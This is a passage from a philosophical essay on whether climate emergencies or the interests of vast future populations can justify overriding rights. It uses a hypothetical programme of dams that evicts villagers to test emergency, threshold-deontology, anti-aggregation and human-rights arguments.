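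Imminence is harder to show. The worst outcomes are decades away, nobody knows how probable they are, and policy can still change the odds. Walzer's condition, read literally, excludes them. But imminence may matter mainly as a sign that gentler means have run out, since Walzer also says that even the gravest danger does not justify killing civilians while a country has other ways to fight and win. The last chance to prevent a harm can come long before the harm, as when a doctor must treat a cancer years before it would kill. On this reading, Mittiga's emergency of action could meet the condition even though the catastrophe is distant.

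A government that acts decades ahead, however, knows much less about the harm it is preventing and about whether a milder measure would have prevented it. It also usually has time to try the milder measure. Britain had only one offensive weapon in 1940, while a government choosing between dams and wind farms has several options. Slow harm could therefore be a supreme emergency in principle, but only once a government had tried the alternatives or could show that it had no time left to try them.

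Some critics think the exemption contradicts Walzer's own attacks on utilitarianism and terrorism. Lund's *Reconsidering “Supreme Emergencies”* (2011) defends him partly on the ground that the doctrine has very tight limits. That is a reason not to loosen one of them for the climate's sake. Jeremy Waldron's *Reflections on “Supreme Emergency”* considers whether a country's enemies could invoke the idea too. The question is awkward for climate policy, because a state that lives on oil revenue could say that the end of fossil fuels threatens its survival, and that it too may override other people's rights.

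Walzer was writing about killing, and a defender of the dams could say that eviction needs less justification than killing. That is reasonable, but the defender then needs another account of when lesser harms are acceptable.

### Floyd's conditions

Rita Floyd, a security scholar at the University of Birmingham, has proposed such an account of "securitisation", which she defines as treating an issue as a security threat and meeting it with measures that most reasonable people would reject in ordinary times. Her *Symposium introduction* summarises the theory from her 2019 book *The Morality of Security*, which sets five conditions for starting securitisation.

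| Condition | What it requires | The dam programme |
|---|---|---|
| Just reason | A real and sufficiently probable danger to the survival or essential character of people, a society, a species or an ecosystem | Arguable for low-lying islands, much harder for human extinction |
| Just object of protection | Whatever the measure protects must serve basic human needs; a state must also respect the needs of outsiders | Met, if the aim is to protect people |
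| Right intention | A sincere aim of protecting what the government says it is protecting | Not met, if the government mainly wants electricity or control of the valley |
| Proportionality | More expected good than harm, counting only the good of averting the danger | Cheap power and new jobs do not count |
| Chance of success | A reasonable chance, and a better one than less harmful alternatives offer | Not met, if wind farms would do as well |

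Floyd's "existential threat" is thus much wider than human extinction. In *Solar Geoengineering* (2023), she applies the conditions to proposals for cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight, for example by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere. Climate change has no aggressor, as war normally does, but her theory also covers threats that people cause through ignorance or neglect. She discusses Kyle Fruh and Marcus Hedahl's 2019 argument that climate change is like an unjust war, and that a state facing disappearance might use such technology in self-defence. Floyd thinks their threshold is too high, since people can lose a way of life without losing their territory. The Saami reindeer herders of the Arctic, for example, may keep their land but lose the snow their way of life depends on.

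Floyd notes that the Saami oppose geoengineering, but her theory does not require the consent of the people an emergency measure is supposed to protect. She thinks the conditions on intention and on the object of protection already stop governments from using those people as a pretext. That may be enough when a measure helps people and does them little harm. It is much less reassuring for people who would also bear the harm, and the villagers in the dam programme would bear nearly all of it.

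Floyd's rules for emergency measures require a government to aim only at the threat, cause as little harm overall as it can, and respect certain human rights throughout. Once the threat has gone, the government must end the measures, preferably with an announcement, and take steps to repair the damage. It can lift a curfew or hold a postponed election, but it can't give back a valley it has flooded. An argument for suspending rights temporarily is therefore a poor justification for the dams, however great the danger.

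Meeting the five conditions only permits a government to act. Floyd thinks it has a duty to use emergency measures when it has tried milder ones and they have failed. Her aim is to make emergency measures rarer, so she concedes that no real case may ever have met the conditions. Ian Loader, a criminologist responding to Floyd, doubts that officials would accept during a crisis that her conditions applied to them, because governments often deny that they are doing anything exceptional.

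### Emergencies without an end date

When a war or epidemic ends, citizens can see whether their government gives up its emergency powers, but warming will last for generations even if emissions stop. Mittiga recognizes the risk that such powers will persist, and complains that the United States has lived under a continuous state of exception since 2001 because terrorism is too vague an enemy to defeat. But he also expects the climate crisis to permanently change what people regard as acceptable government, perhaps to the point where sustainability matters more to them than many individual freedoms. That is hard to reconcile with the assurance that rights will return when the emergency passes.

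Missed targets make the difficulty worse. McLaughlin reports that in 2022 the philosopher Darrel Moellendorf judged that the world would probably miss 1.5°C without substantial geoengineering. A government that has suspended rights to meet a deadline can set another when the first one passes, and keep the powers. The usual remedy is to make emergency powers lapse unless parliament renews them. That works if parliament remains free, but Mittiga's own list of possible measures includes deciding who may stand for election.

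Walzer once wrote that, under nuclear deterrence, supreme emergency "has become a permanent condition", and he found the threat to destroy an enemy's cities immoral but defensible. He thought the threat was bearable partly because it injured and confined nobody, and people in Moscow and New York led normal lives under it. He doubted that anyone would have accepted it for long if keeping the peace had meant restraining millions of people. Permanent climate rule of the kind Mittiga describes, by contrast, would restrain people every day.

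### Rulers who cause the emergency

Many governments that declare a climate emergency have spent decades allowing the emissions that produced it. Mittiga rejects emergency powers when a government is the source of the danger, and gives the example of Chile, where police used force in October 2019 against students peacefully protesting a rise in metro fares. The protests spread, some turned violent, and the government sent in more troops and imposed curfews. Mittiga thinks these measures were illegitimate because the government had created the threat and could have calmed people with talks, social policies or an apology. He does not apply the same reasoning to governments that allowed the climate crisis to develop.

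American officials said that the atomic bombs saved lives, because the alternative was an invasion and more firebombing. Walzer, discussing Hiroshima, replies that they were themselves threatening the slaughter they claimed to be averting. He argues that their demand for unconditional surrender had made it seem necessary, and that they should have tried to negotiate first. A government that says it must flood a valley for hydropower or go on burning coal is reasoning in the same way if it could close the coal plants by other means but does not want to pay for them.

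Gardiner (2009), in *Is 'Arming the Future' with Geoengineering Really the Lesser Evil?*, raises a similar suspicion about climate engineering. In 2006 the atmospheric chemist Paul Crutzen had called for research into reflecting sunlight because the world seemed unable to cut its emissions. Others argued that such research would arm future generations with a lesser evil in case they faced catastrophe. Gardiner objects that this argument rests on contested assumptions and obscures what it means to choose an evil and whether doing so has further moral consequences. He also distrusts the argument because it is convenient for people in rich countries. They could still cut their emissions, but the argument lets them see preparing a dangerous technology for their descendants as the responsible thing to do.

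A government can reply that its citizens need protection no matter who put them in danger. Some governments also bear little blame, since a newly elected one may have opposed its predecessors' policies for years and a small island state has emitted almost nothing. The reply is sound, but blame still affects who should bear the burden. A state that helped to cause the danger has reason to turn first to the industries and consumers that profited from the emissions, and the villagers should come much later.

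Svoboda's *Geoengineering, Agent-Regret, and the Lesser of Two Evils Argument* examines a different objection, that a climate emergency might be a genuine moral dilemma in which even the best available option is wrong. Such a dilemma would explain why choosing the lesser evil can still feel like wrongdoing. But philosophers dispute whether genuine dilemmas exist, and if they do, an official who faces one may get no useful guidance.

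### Whether democracy has failed

Mittiga's conclusion matters in practice only if democracy or rights are what block climate action. A reply on the left-wing website ZNetwork argues that Western countries have not tried democracy because they are oligarchies, in which money shapes politics, corporations own the press, and party machines filter the candidates before voters choose. If so, decades of weak climate policy are not evidence against democracy.

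The reply concentrates on the Gilets Jaunes, the French movement that protested against higher fuel taxes in 2018, which Mittiga cites as a case of the public defeating climate policy. Its authors point out that the tax fell hardest on workers who had to drive, and that the movement's own assembly linked the end of the world to the end of the month with the words "same logic, same struggle". They want citizens' assemblies, made up of ordinary people chosen by lottery, to make binding climate law. Britain's climate assembly backed bold limits on air travel but could only recommend them, while the French government put some of its assembly's proposals into effect. The authors add that climate policy affects what people eat and how they travel, so it needs willing cooperation as well as obedience.

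They are right that opposing an unfair tax is different from opposing climate action. But the Gilets Jaunes are not Mittiga's only evidence. Voters in Washington State rejected a carbon charge, and American campaigners fought efficiency standards for light bulbs for twelve years until they won. And if no Western state is a real democracy, nobody there has shown that a real one would do better. The reply is stronger against the claim of necessity. A government that has not tried fairer taxes, or an assembly with real power, cannot honestly say it has run out of democratic options.

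### The same reasoning in citizens' hands

If a government loses its legitimacy by failing to keep people safe, citizens may ask why they should obey it. Extinction Rebellion, a protest movement that began in Britain in 2018, argued in its founding declaration that the government had forfeited its legitimacy in this way. Mittiga does not go that far, because he treats legitimacy and the duty to obey as separate questions.

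McLaughlin thinks protest is the most promising place to connect extinction with climate justice. Philosophers who write about climate justice have seldom mentioned extinction, because every limit on warming they defend would rule it out. Their theories set out what each country should do if the others also do their share, but governments have not done their share. Given that failure, the possible scale of the disaster may affect which forms of protest and resistance are justified.

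Many climate protesters practise civil disobedience, breaking the law openly and peacefully and accepting the punishment. The Swedish writer Andreas Malm thinks this is not enough. In 2021 he defended sabotaging fossil-fuel infrastructure, arguing that the value weighed against property rights "must tend towards the infinite". Lierre Keith, a radical environmentalist, says that no mass movement will form in time, so a committed minority has to act.

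McLaughlin points out that protesters may not need the threat of extinction to justify going beyond civil disobedience. Even the liberal philosopher John Rawls, whose account of civil disobedience is among the strictest, required civility only of people living in a nearly just state, and countries that do much to cause climate change are unlikely to be nearly just. Serious injustice might therefore be enough to justify covert or destructive protest. The remaining question is how much further a catastrophic risk would allow protesters to go. McLaughlin also notes that the radicals ask for less than their talk of war suggests. They largely confine themselves to damaging property, and one of Malm's main examples is letting down the tyres of large cars and leaving a notice so that nobody drives off unawares.

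McLaughlin worries that an appeal to extinction can become a "blank cheque", and Malm's arithmetic supports this worry. Giving infinite weight to preventing extinction would justify injuring drivers as easily as deflating their tyres, so Malm's restraint must come from some other moral belief. Militants might also drive supporters away, since mass movements usually grow by making broad demands and using moderate tactics. McLaughlin leaves open whether militants have this effect, and whether a peaceful movement could succeed without them.

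Protesters and governments are in different positions when they appeal to an emergency. The owner of a large car contributes to the harm and loses an hour, whereas the villagers have contributed almost nothing and lose their homes. The protester also risks arrest, while no one is likely to punish the officials who evict the villagers. But nobody elected the protester, and no parliament will review what a saboteur decides in secret. The villagers could also appeal to an emergency. The water would destroy their community, the diggers are already at the mouth of the valley, and the government has ignored their refusal. On Walzer's two conditions, their claim to be in an emergency is at least as good as the government's. If such a claim justifies anything, theirs might justify disabling the diggers.

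## The view that rights set limits on what the future can justify

The villagers in the dam programme can object that the government has no right to drive them out, however much good it expects to do. This objection is simpler than claiming an emergency of their own.

Robert Nozick gave this view its usual name in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), where he described rights as side constraints. They limit the pursuit of any goal, including the goal of keeping the total number of rights violations as low as possible. On his view, a government may not evict 100,000 people to stop a neighbouring state from evicting 200,000. His reason was that people live separate lives. A patient can accept a painful operation for the sake of better health later, but society is not a larger person who can make the same trade. The people evicted would lose their homes for the benefit of others.

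Ronald Dworkin, in *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), compared rights to trumps. A right beats the ordinary argument that a policy would make the community better off overall, so a minister cannot justify closing a newspaper by showing that most readers would be happier without it. Neither Dworkin nor Nozick committed himself to rights without exceptions. Nozick left open whether people may breach constraints to avoid what he called "catastrophic moral horror". Dworkin allowed a government to override a right to prevent a catastrophe, and to override less fundamental rights for a clear and major public benefit. The dams' defenders will appeal to those exceptions. Extinction is a catastrophe, but it is much less clear that lowering its probability by one in a million counts as preventing one.

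Alan Gewirth argued in 1981 that some rights have no exceptions. In his example, terrorists threaten to destroy a city with nuclear weapons unless a man named Abrams tortures his mother to death. Gewirth thought that Abrams must refuse, and that the terrorists would be responsible for any deaths that followed, because their own informed choice would come between his refusal and those deaths. He concluded that innocent people have an absolute right not to become the intended victims of a homicidal project.

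That right would stop the police from shooting villagers who refused to leave, but not from evicting them, since eviction is not homicide. Gewirth's point about responsibility also fits climate change badly. Other countries emit most of the carbon dioxide that endangers any one country, but a government that runs coal plants is partly responsible for the danger.

### Doing harm, allowing it and using people

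Deontologists, who hold that some acts are wrong even when they have the best results, disagree about which harms rights forbid. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* describes the distinctions they use most, including the one between killing and failing to save. Someone who holds a baby's head under water kills it, while someone who walks past a baby face down in a puddle fails to save it. Both behave terribly, but many deontologists think the ban on killing is much stricter than the duty to save, because nobody can save everyone. For example, a person with one rope may throw it to two drowning swimmers and leave a third.

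Another distinction is whether an act uses the person it harms. A runaway trolley is about to kill five workers, and a bystander can switch it to a side track where it will kill one. Most people think the bystander may do so, but almost nobody thinks a surgeon may kill a healthy patient to give the organs to five people who would otherwise die. Each act kills one person and saves five, but the surgeon needs the patient's body, whereas the bystander would still save the five if the side track were empty.

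The dams would generate just as much power if nobody had ever lived in the valley, so a ban on using people as a means does not protect the villagers. A ban on doing harm protects them better, because the government creates a new danger, whereas the bystander in the trolley problem only diverts an existing one. The government must also aim at removing the villagers, since it cannot fill the reservoir until they have gone. This counts against the defence that it aims at clean power and merely foresees that people will lose their homes.

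But burning coal also does harm. If the government keeps its coal plants, it contributes to warming, and the people harmed by that warming can appeal to the same ban. The villagers' best answer is that the government can respect both groups by closing the plants and building something else.

Factory operators who make solar panels with forced labour harm the workers and use their labour, so they break both rules. A foreign government that buys the panels only aids the operators, and some deontologists treat aiding more leniently. On their view, a man may drive terrorists to the place where they will kill a policeman if his family will otherwise die, but he may not kill the policeman himself. By that standard, good enough results could justify buying the panels. Many people will find the standard too lenient for a regular customer whose money keeps the factories open.

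A government that stays silent about another state's abuses allows harm but does not do it, so good results can justify its silence more easily than if it had done the harm itself. Lifting existing sanctions is harder to classify. Some deontologists say that a doctor who disconnects a life-support machine merely allows a death, provided that the same medical team connected it and could justifiably have given it to another patient. A government that lifts its own sanctions might likewise say that it is only withdrawing protection it had supplied. But this defence works only if the withdrawal returns people to a morally appropriate starting point, and forced labour is not one.

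*Shouldn't it matter to the victim?* raises the general objection that distinctions of this kind make no difference to the person who suffers. A family that loses its home to a reservoir is no worse off than one that loses it to the sea. The discussion of that essay also contains a practical defence of the stricter rule against doing harm. It can be easy to create a crisis and then "solve" it by sacrificing other people, so a society that permits such solutions gives the powerful a reason to create crises. For example, a government that already wanted the valley for other reasons might use a climate emergency to justify taking it.

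### Thresholds

Few people can accept an absolute ban. Suppose a hidden nuclear device will kill a million people unless an official tortures one innocent person. Many people would think it monstrous to refuse, although Kant endorsed the saying that justice should be done even if the world perishes. Threshold deontologists hold that side constraints apply until the harm to be averted passes some high level. The legal philosopher Michael Moore defended this view in a 1989 article on torture. As Alexander (2000) describes Moore's position in *Deontology at the Threshold*, nobody may torture an innocent person to save two or three others, but saving a large enough number makes it permissible and perhaps obligatory. Walzer's supreme emergency has the same structure.

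Some threshold deontologists set the same threshold for every constraint. Others use a sliding scale, on which a small lie needs much less justification than a killing.

Zamir and Medina, in *Law, Economics, and Morality*, propose using mathematical threshold functions to decide when someone may infringe a constraint. They want to keep the precision of economic analysis without giving up moral limits. Let *B* be the good that an act secures and *H* the harm to the people whose rights it infringes, measured in the same units. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis permits the act if *B* is greater than *H*. A threshold function requires more, and simple versions look like this:

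- a fixed margin: *B > H + K*
- a multiple: *B > m × H*
- both together: *B > K + m × H*

Here *K* is a fixed amount of good and *m* is a number greater than one. With only a fixed margin of a million lives, a government would need a million lives' worth of benefit to evict one family, but hardly more to evict a whole valley. With only a multiple of ten, it could evict one person to save about ten lives, a standard many people would think too low. With both, it would need a serious reason for any eviction and a stronger one for a large eviction.

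Suppose the rule for the dam programme is a simple multiple: the government must save at least ten lives for each person it displaces. It then needs a million expected lives. If only people now alive count, the dams save 8,000 and the rule forbids them. If 10 trillion future people count, the dams save 10 million and pass ten times over. The estimates of the future from the longtermist literature give these results:

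| Lives at stake | Expected lives saved per person displaced | Does the rule allow the dams? |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion (people now alive) | 0.08 | No |
| 1 trillion | 10 | Only just |
| 10 trillion (the running example) | 100 | Yes |
| 100 trillion | 1,000 | Yes |
| 10 quadrillion | 100,000 | Yes |
| 1 trillion trillion | 10 trillion | Yes |

The figure of 1 trillion assumes a 1 per cent risk of extinction in every century. If the risk from other causes, such as nuclear war, were slightly higher, humanity could expect a shorter future, so the rule would forbid the dams and the villagers would keep their homes.

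### Whether any threshold is arbitrary

Larry Alexander's main objection to thresholds is that nobody can explain why they fall where they do. If saving a thousand lives justifies torture, why not nine hundred? Moore, in *The Rationality of Threshold Deontology* (2018), restates the objection as the claim that thresholds are alien additions, made to rescue deontology from otherwise devastating counterexamples. Defenders can reply that many real distinctions lack sharp boundaries. Nobody can name the day a child becomes an adult, yet children and adults differ, and the law sets an age because a line is needed. Ten lives per person displaced is a similar stipulation, and the villagers could reasonably ask who chose it.

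Moore thinks the answer to Alexander depends on how we understand deontology. If a constraint is a very weighty reason, a threshold needs no special explanation, because it is the point where opposing reasons outweigh the constraint. If instead a constraint rules out appeals to good consequences altogether, deontologists must explain how those consequences can count once the threshold is reached.

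Alexander also showed that thresholds give odd results in cases that fall just short of them. If the dams would save 999,999 people from a flood that is sure to come, one fewer than the rule requires, an official could make the dams permissible by moving one more person into the danger zone. The dams would save that person along with everyone else, but 100,000 villagers would lose their homes because of the move. A threshold deontologist can block this by refusing to count people whom officials put in danger for this purpose, but whether the villagers kept their homes would still depend on whether one more person happened to live on the coast.

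It is also unclear what a government may do once a programme has crossed the line. If only consequences matter from then on, the government could refuse to compensate the villagers whenever the money would save more lives elsewhere. But a deontologist can hold that crossing the line permits only the act that averts the disaster, and that the villagers keep their claim to compensation.

Critics have also argued that a sliding scale amounts to consequentialism with extra weight on the harms one does oneself. This is nearly true of the dam programme, where a rule of ten lives per eviction gives evictions heavy weight. The extra weight matters a great deal when a government compares one group of living people with another, but much less when it compares living people with trillions of future people.

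### Whether a vast future defeats every threshold

In *Bednets versus Rocket Ships*, Hupfer argues that a ban on serious harm cannot solve longtermists' problem of neglecting people alive today. If the ban is absolute, it undermines longtermism, because repeatedly prioritizing the future would seriously harm people in need. If high enough stakes can override the ban, the tens of trillions of possible future lives will always override it. Hupfer is concerned with money moving away from poor countries, not with eviction, but the dilemma applies to the dams too.

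Greaves and MacAskill's figures make the difficulty worse. On their main guess about the number of future people, as Hupfer reports it, spending $100 on preparing for pandemics has an expected benefit of about 200 million additional lives. Under the rule of ten lives per person, a project with that expected benefit could displace 20 million people. Raising the multiple does little to help, because on the same guess the dams would pass any multiple below 10 trillion.

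Hupfer's "always" depends on which consequences a threshold deontologist counts. Moore's position, as Alexander describes it, gives special importance to averting horrible consequences, as opposed to making people very well off. Extinction would horribly kill everyone alive. It would also prevent trillions of people from being born, but a threshold deontologist may deny that this is horrible in the relevant sense. If only the deaths count, the figure for the dams returns to 8,000 lives, well below the threshold.

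A threshold deontologist could also require the danger to be probable and the measure likely to prevent it. The official who tortures to find the bomb expects to save a million people, whereas the government that builds the dams expects that they will almost certainly make no difference to whether humanity survives. The government could not get around this requirement by pointing to a larger plan, because lowering the risk by one percentage point would take 10,000 such programmes and displace a billion people.

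A minimum probability seems as arbitrary as a minimum number of lives, and anyone who defends one needs to explain why tiny chances should not simply add up. Several philosophers have tried to do so by asking what each person could say against a policy.

### Many small claims against one grave claim

Curran (2025), in *Longtermism and aggregation*, describes a bystander who sees an unconscious man on a railway line and can stop an approaching train, which will make every passenger late. The bystander ought to stop the train however many passengers it carries, and most people think so even if the passengers' combined inconvenience would be worse than one death. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon explains such cases by asking what principles people could reasonably reject. Each person may object to a principle only because of what it would do to them, and no passenger has an objection as strong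 as the man's. Frances Kamm argues that even weighing small inconveniences against a death disrespects the person who would die.

Most people would save ten people from paralysis before saving one from death, so a rule against ever adding up different people's claims would be hard to accept. Alex Voorhoeve therefore lets smaller claims count together if each is serious enough compared with the greatest one. His test is how much people may favour themselves. They need not give up their own lives to save a stranger, but they may not let the stranger die to avoid a headache. If it would be wrong for someone to let a stranger die to avoid a certain harm, the prospect of that harm gives them no relevant claim against the stranger.

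Curran applies these ideas to a donor who can either pay for medical treatment or fund research on AI safety. The treatment will almost certainly save ten patients who would otherwise die. The research will halve a one-in-a-million risk of a catastrophe that would kill 100 million people. On average, the research saves 50 lives, five times as many as the treatment.

Each of the 100 million gains only a one-in-two-million chance of survival, while each patient is almost certain to survive as a result. Curran compares the small risk to the risk of crossing a road to help a choking child, which nobody could decently refuse to take. So the 100 million have no relevant claims against the patients, and their number doesn't matter.

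The donor might answer that the claims of 50 people who will actually die are as serious as the patients' claims. Curran agrees that this would be right if the risks were independent, because the donor could then expect about 50 separate deaths. But a catastrophe kills everybody or nobody, so there is no outcome in which 50 people die. If the patients are chosen, the donor will almost certainly not have failed to save anyone else. On this view, each of the 100 million claims against death is discounted by 99.99995 per cent.

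The dam programme would reduce each living person's risk of dying in an extinction by one in a million, roughly the risk of dying while driving a few hundred kilometres. Most people would accept a risk that small to save a stranger's home. So under Voorhoeve's test, neither 8 billion nor 10 trillion people have relevant claims against a villager who is certain to lose a home. The villagers also have a stronger case than the patients, because they are asking the government not to harm them, while the patients are asking for help.

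Longtermists could instead compare death with the loss of a home first and discount for probability afterwards. Death is the graver harm, so the claims of those at risk of death would count, and their sum could outweigh the villagers' claims. Curran responds with the example of a flight path over an island where one person lives. The flights will save many passengers a lot of time, but very occasionally a plane might crash on the islander. If people compare death with inconvenience before discounting for probability, the passengers' claims don't count, and no airline may ever fly over the island, however small the risk.

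In *Strong longtermism and the challenge from anti-aggregative moral views*, Heikkinen (2022) disputes the premise that constraints lapse when stakes are high enough. Heikkinen argues that the premise looks plausible because the usual examples weigh a minor constraint against grave claims. For example, someone may lie to a murderer to save ten people, each of whom has much more at stake than the murderer does. The premise looks far less plausible when the large stakes consist of tiny claims, since nobody should let one person die to prevent every broken fingernail in the history of the universe.

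Preventing extinction would also benefit most of its beneficiaries by allowing them to exist, which is less urgent than rescuing someone. Heikkinen thinks that coming into existence may benefit a person, but less than escaping extreme poverty benefits someone already poor. On this view, a possible future person's claim is weak even before it is discounted for probability. Curran's argument does not need this premise, because she grants for the sake of argument that future people have the same claims as the living. She also sets aside the problem that present choices affect who will exist.

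Greaves and MacAskill replied to such views with cases in which tiny benefits to each person create a duty, such as fighting in the Second World War or cutting one's emissions. Heikkinen answers that small benefits can matter without outweighing everything. For example, someone may have a duty to vote, but not if voting means leaving a person to die.

Heikkinen also borrows a case from the philosopher Johann Frick. A million children will die without a vaccine, and officials must choose between two. One vaccine leaves each child with a 1 per cent risk of death, so about 10,000 will die, but nobody can tell which. The other protects everyone except 10,000 children with a known gene, whom it will kill. Most people prefer the vaccine that spreads the risk, although about as many children die either way. The villagers are like the children with the gene, because officials know in advance exactly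 who will be harmed.

This preference for identifiable people has a limit, though. Heikkinen accepts that we should not sacrifice an unlimited number of unidentified lives to save one identified person, and follows Frick in treating the strongest individual claim as only part of what makes an act right. On this more moderate view, an overwhelmingly large expected benefit might still outweigh an identified person's claim. Benefits to a vast future could then justify overriding the villagers' rights, as they could under a threshold.

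### The volcano

Refusing to add up small chances can lead to a conclusion most people would reject, as Curran explains in *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People*, a chapter in *Essays on Longtermism* (2025). In Curran's example, a volcano has a 0.05 per cent chance of erupting and killing all 10 million people in a city. A government can pay either for an expensive engineering project that would protect them or for treatment to save Donald, a patient elsewhere who will otherwise die. The project would save 5,000 lives on average, and most people think the government should build it. But it raises each resident's chance of survival by only 1 in 2,000, and without it either everyone in the city would die or no one would. The reasoning that protects the villagers therefore implies that the government should save Donald instead.

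Curran first replies that governments should judge whole programmes of protection. One flood barrier may never save anybody, but a country that builds barriers on every river can be nearly certain of saving someone, and that person has a claim as grave as Donald's. Programmes against extinction would need far too many projects to reach the same confidence. But she sees two weaknesses in this reply. First, a programme with a 70 per cent chance of saving lives seems worth having, yet its beneficiaries' claims are weaker than Donald's unless some of them may be added together. Second, a government could claim to justify a useless project, such as a pointless dam, by including it in a successful national flood plan.

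Her other reply concerns why the probability is low. Engineers know that earthquake-resistant buildings save lives, and doubt only whether an earthquake will come, which it probably will over a long enough period. But people cannot control what happens in the far future, and waiting longer does not make them more confident that their efforts to protect it worked. This reply helps justify precautions against earthquakes and volcanoes, but not a reliable defence against an extremely rare disaster, which may still be sensible.

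Curran suspects that no moral theory can both require saving the man on the railway line in every case and let governments guard against improbable catastrophes. Anyone who finds the volcano case decisive has a reason to allow some adding up of small chances, which weakens the villagers' protection. But the volcano project makes nobody leave home, and the government did not cause the illness that kills Donald. So someone can add up small chances when deciding whom to help but not when deciding whom to harm.

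Defenders of that position still have to explain why governments may clear homes for a motorway that saves each driver a few minutes. Compensation is part of the answer, but a whole community that loses its valley cannot use the money to buy another one.

The dams' defenders can also make their case without appealing to extinction. Heat, floods and failed harvests will kill people even if humanity survives, and a government can reasonably expect large emission cuts to save some of them. These people's claims are at least as grave as the villagers' and do not depend on how many people will live in the distant future. But to meet the rule of ten lives per person displaced, the dams would have to save a million people by avoiding 250 million tonnes of emissions.

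## The view that climate protection is itself a human-rights duty

Many philosophers and human-rights lawyers say that the people whom heat, floods and failed harvests will kill have human-rights claims against the governments and companies that are warming the planet. On this view, a minister is wrong to talk of choosing between the climate and human rights, because people's rights are at stake either way.

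### Life, health and subsistence

The philosopher Simon Caney set out this view in *Climate Change, Human Rights, and Moral Thresholds* (2010). He takes human rights to be minimum protections for every person, with priority over aims such as economic growth or greater total happiness. He relies on only three rights and states each in its least demanding form. People must not arbitrarily deprive others of life, create serious threats to their health, or deprive them of the means of subsistence. Stated this way, the rights only forbid harm, so even someone who denies that rich countries owe poor ones any help can accept them.

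Greenhouse gas emissions make floods and storms worse, bring malaria to new places, and dry out fields that feed people. The emitters know this, and many could emit less without losing anything essential. Caney concludes from this that climate change violates human rights. On his account, gains elsewhere do not excuse emissions that cause deaths from drought, just as a factory's profits do not excuse poisoning a well. A cost-benefit analyst might accept those deaths if the gains were large enough. Caney's reasoning also limits climate policy. A biofuel scheme that raised food prices until people went hungry would infringe the right to subsistence, as a drought caused by emissions does.

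Thinking in terms of rights also changes the case for the dams. People alive in 2150 will have a right to food and water, and today's emissions can infringe it. But someone who never exists has no rights, so extinction would infringe only the rights of the people it killed. Under Caney's argument, the government therefore cannot weigh the rights of people who would never be born against those of the villagers.

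### Necessities and luxuries

The American philosopher Henry Shue argued in *Basic Rights* (1980) that security and subsistence are basic because nobody can fully enjoy any other right without them. A starving person, for example, can't make much use of a free press. Shue thought every basic right gives others duties to avoid depriving people of it, to protect them from anyone who would, and to help those already deprived.

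In *Subsistence Emissions and Luxury Emissions* (1993), Shue considered who should bear the cost of slowing climate change. The lawyers Richard Stewart and Jonathan Wiener wanted a single treaty on all greenhouse gases, so that countries could make cuts wherever they cost least. Shue objected that this treats methane from a poor family's rice paddy the same as carbon dioxide from a rich family's oversized car. He thought it unfair to make some people give up necessities so that others could keep their luxuries. Luxury emissions should therefore be cut first, and emissions people need to live last. A year earlier he had written that even in an emergency, people pawn the jewellery before they sell the blankets.

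Shue's rule is about emissions, but the reason for it applies to any burden of climate policy, including the loss of a home, which is a necessity. Suppose the dams run for 50 years, so that they avoid 5 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. A return flight across the Atlantic emits roughly a tonne per passenger, so five million people could achieve as much by each giving up one such flight a year. By Shue's reasoning, the government should look for cuts like these before it floods the valley. A government looking for the cheapest cut will often choose the valley instead, because poor farmers' houses and fields have a low market price.

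The rule has difficulties. People disagree about what counts as a luxury, and someone who flies to a parent's funeral will not think of the flight as one. Hotel workers may depend on other people's holidays for their subsistence. If rich countries delay too long, cutting luxury emissions may also no longer be enough. Shue later stressed that poor people need energy and not emissions, so rich countries could help by making clean energy cheap. Governments could then delay having to choose between necessities, but only if rich countries paid for the clean energy.

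### Whether the trade-off has only moved

Critics can reply that recognizing rights on both sides of the conflict doesn't settle which should take priority. Suppose the government has already cut the luxuries and has nowhere to put a wind farm. Either the villagers are evicted or people on a distant coast die. Someone who wants as few rights violations as possible will count the people on each side and may well order the evictions, which Nozick's side constraints forbid. So people who agree that climate change violates rights can still disagree about the dams. The language of rights may even help the government, since a minister can now claim that the evictions protect human rights.

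The objection is correct, but the conflict is now narrower. The government can no longer weigh economic growth, or trillions of people who might never exist, against the villagers. It must point to real people who will suffer losses as serious as losing a home.

The two duties also differ in that a government can protect the coast in many ways but can respect the villagers' right not to be evicted only by not evicting them. The duties truly conflict only if every way of protecting the coast wrongs somebody as badly as the evictions would, and the courts have repeatedly returned to this point.

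### Limits and emergencies in law

Courts let governments limit most rights for a good reason, and many apply a proportionality test, which asks whether the measure has a legitimate aim, whether it helps to achieve that aim, whether a milder measure would work as well, and whether the harm is excessive compared with the gain. The dams easily pass the first two steps. At the third, the government could argue that the dams are necessary because even wind farms that avoided 99 per cent as much carbon dioxide would be slightly less effective. But at the last step, judges would weigh the evictions against the extra 2.5 million tonnes of carbon dioxide the dams would avoid. A court that wanted evidence for each claimed benefit would be unlikely to accept the longtermist formula's value of 100,000 lives for that same 1 per cent.

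In a 1997 comment on evictions, the UN committee that monitors the treaty on economic and social rights said that governments must explore all feasible alternatives with the people affected before evicting a large group, and that evictions must not leave anyone homeless.

A government can go further in an emergency by derogating, which means formally suspending some of its treaty obligations. Article 4 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, the main UN treaty on civil liberties, sets the conditions. The emergency must threaten "the life of the nation", and the government must officially proclaim it and notify the other parties. It may go only as far as the situation strictly requires, and it may not discriminate solely on grounds such as race, sex or religion. No emergency allows a government to suspend:

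- the right to life
- the bans on torture, cruel treatment and medical experiments without consent
- the bans on slavery and servitude
- the ban on jailing people merely because they cannot fulfil a contract
- the ban on punishing people under retroactive criminal laws
- the right to recognition as a person before the law
- freedom of thought, conscience and religion

Free speech, assembly, elections, freedom of movement and the protection of the home are not on the list. On paper, a government could therefore proclaim a climate emergency and suspend much of what Mittiga would allow it to suspend. But in 2001 the Human Rights Committee, the body of experts that monitors the Covenant, said that such measures must be exceptional and temporary. A government that expects the danger to last for generations will find it hard to call its measures temporary. The committee added that an emergency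 can never justify forcibly transferring a population without grounds that international law permits, which is a crime against humanity. An eviction for a dam may have lawful grounds, but the government would have to establish them in the ordinary way, without relying on the emergency.

The phrase "life of the nation" fits a low-lying island better than a large country that wants hydropower. It also doesn't refer to human extinction, so the dams' one-in-a-million reduction in extinction risk would not by itself meet the condition.

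These rules restrict governments that infringe rights themselves far more than governments that stay silent about infringements elsewhere. The Covenant binds a state towards people in its territory or under its jurisdiction, so the United States would not have needed a derogation to say less about Xinjiang.

### Germany: spreading the burden

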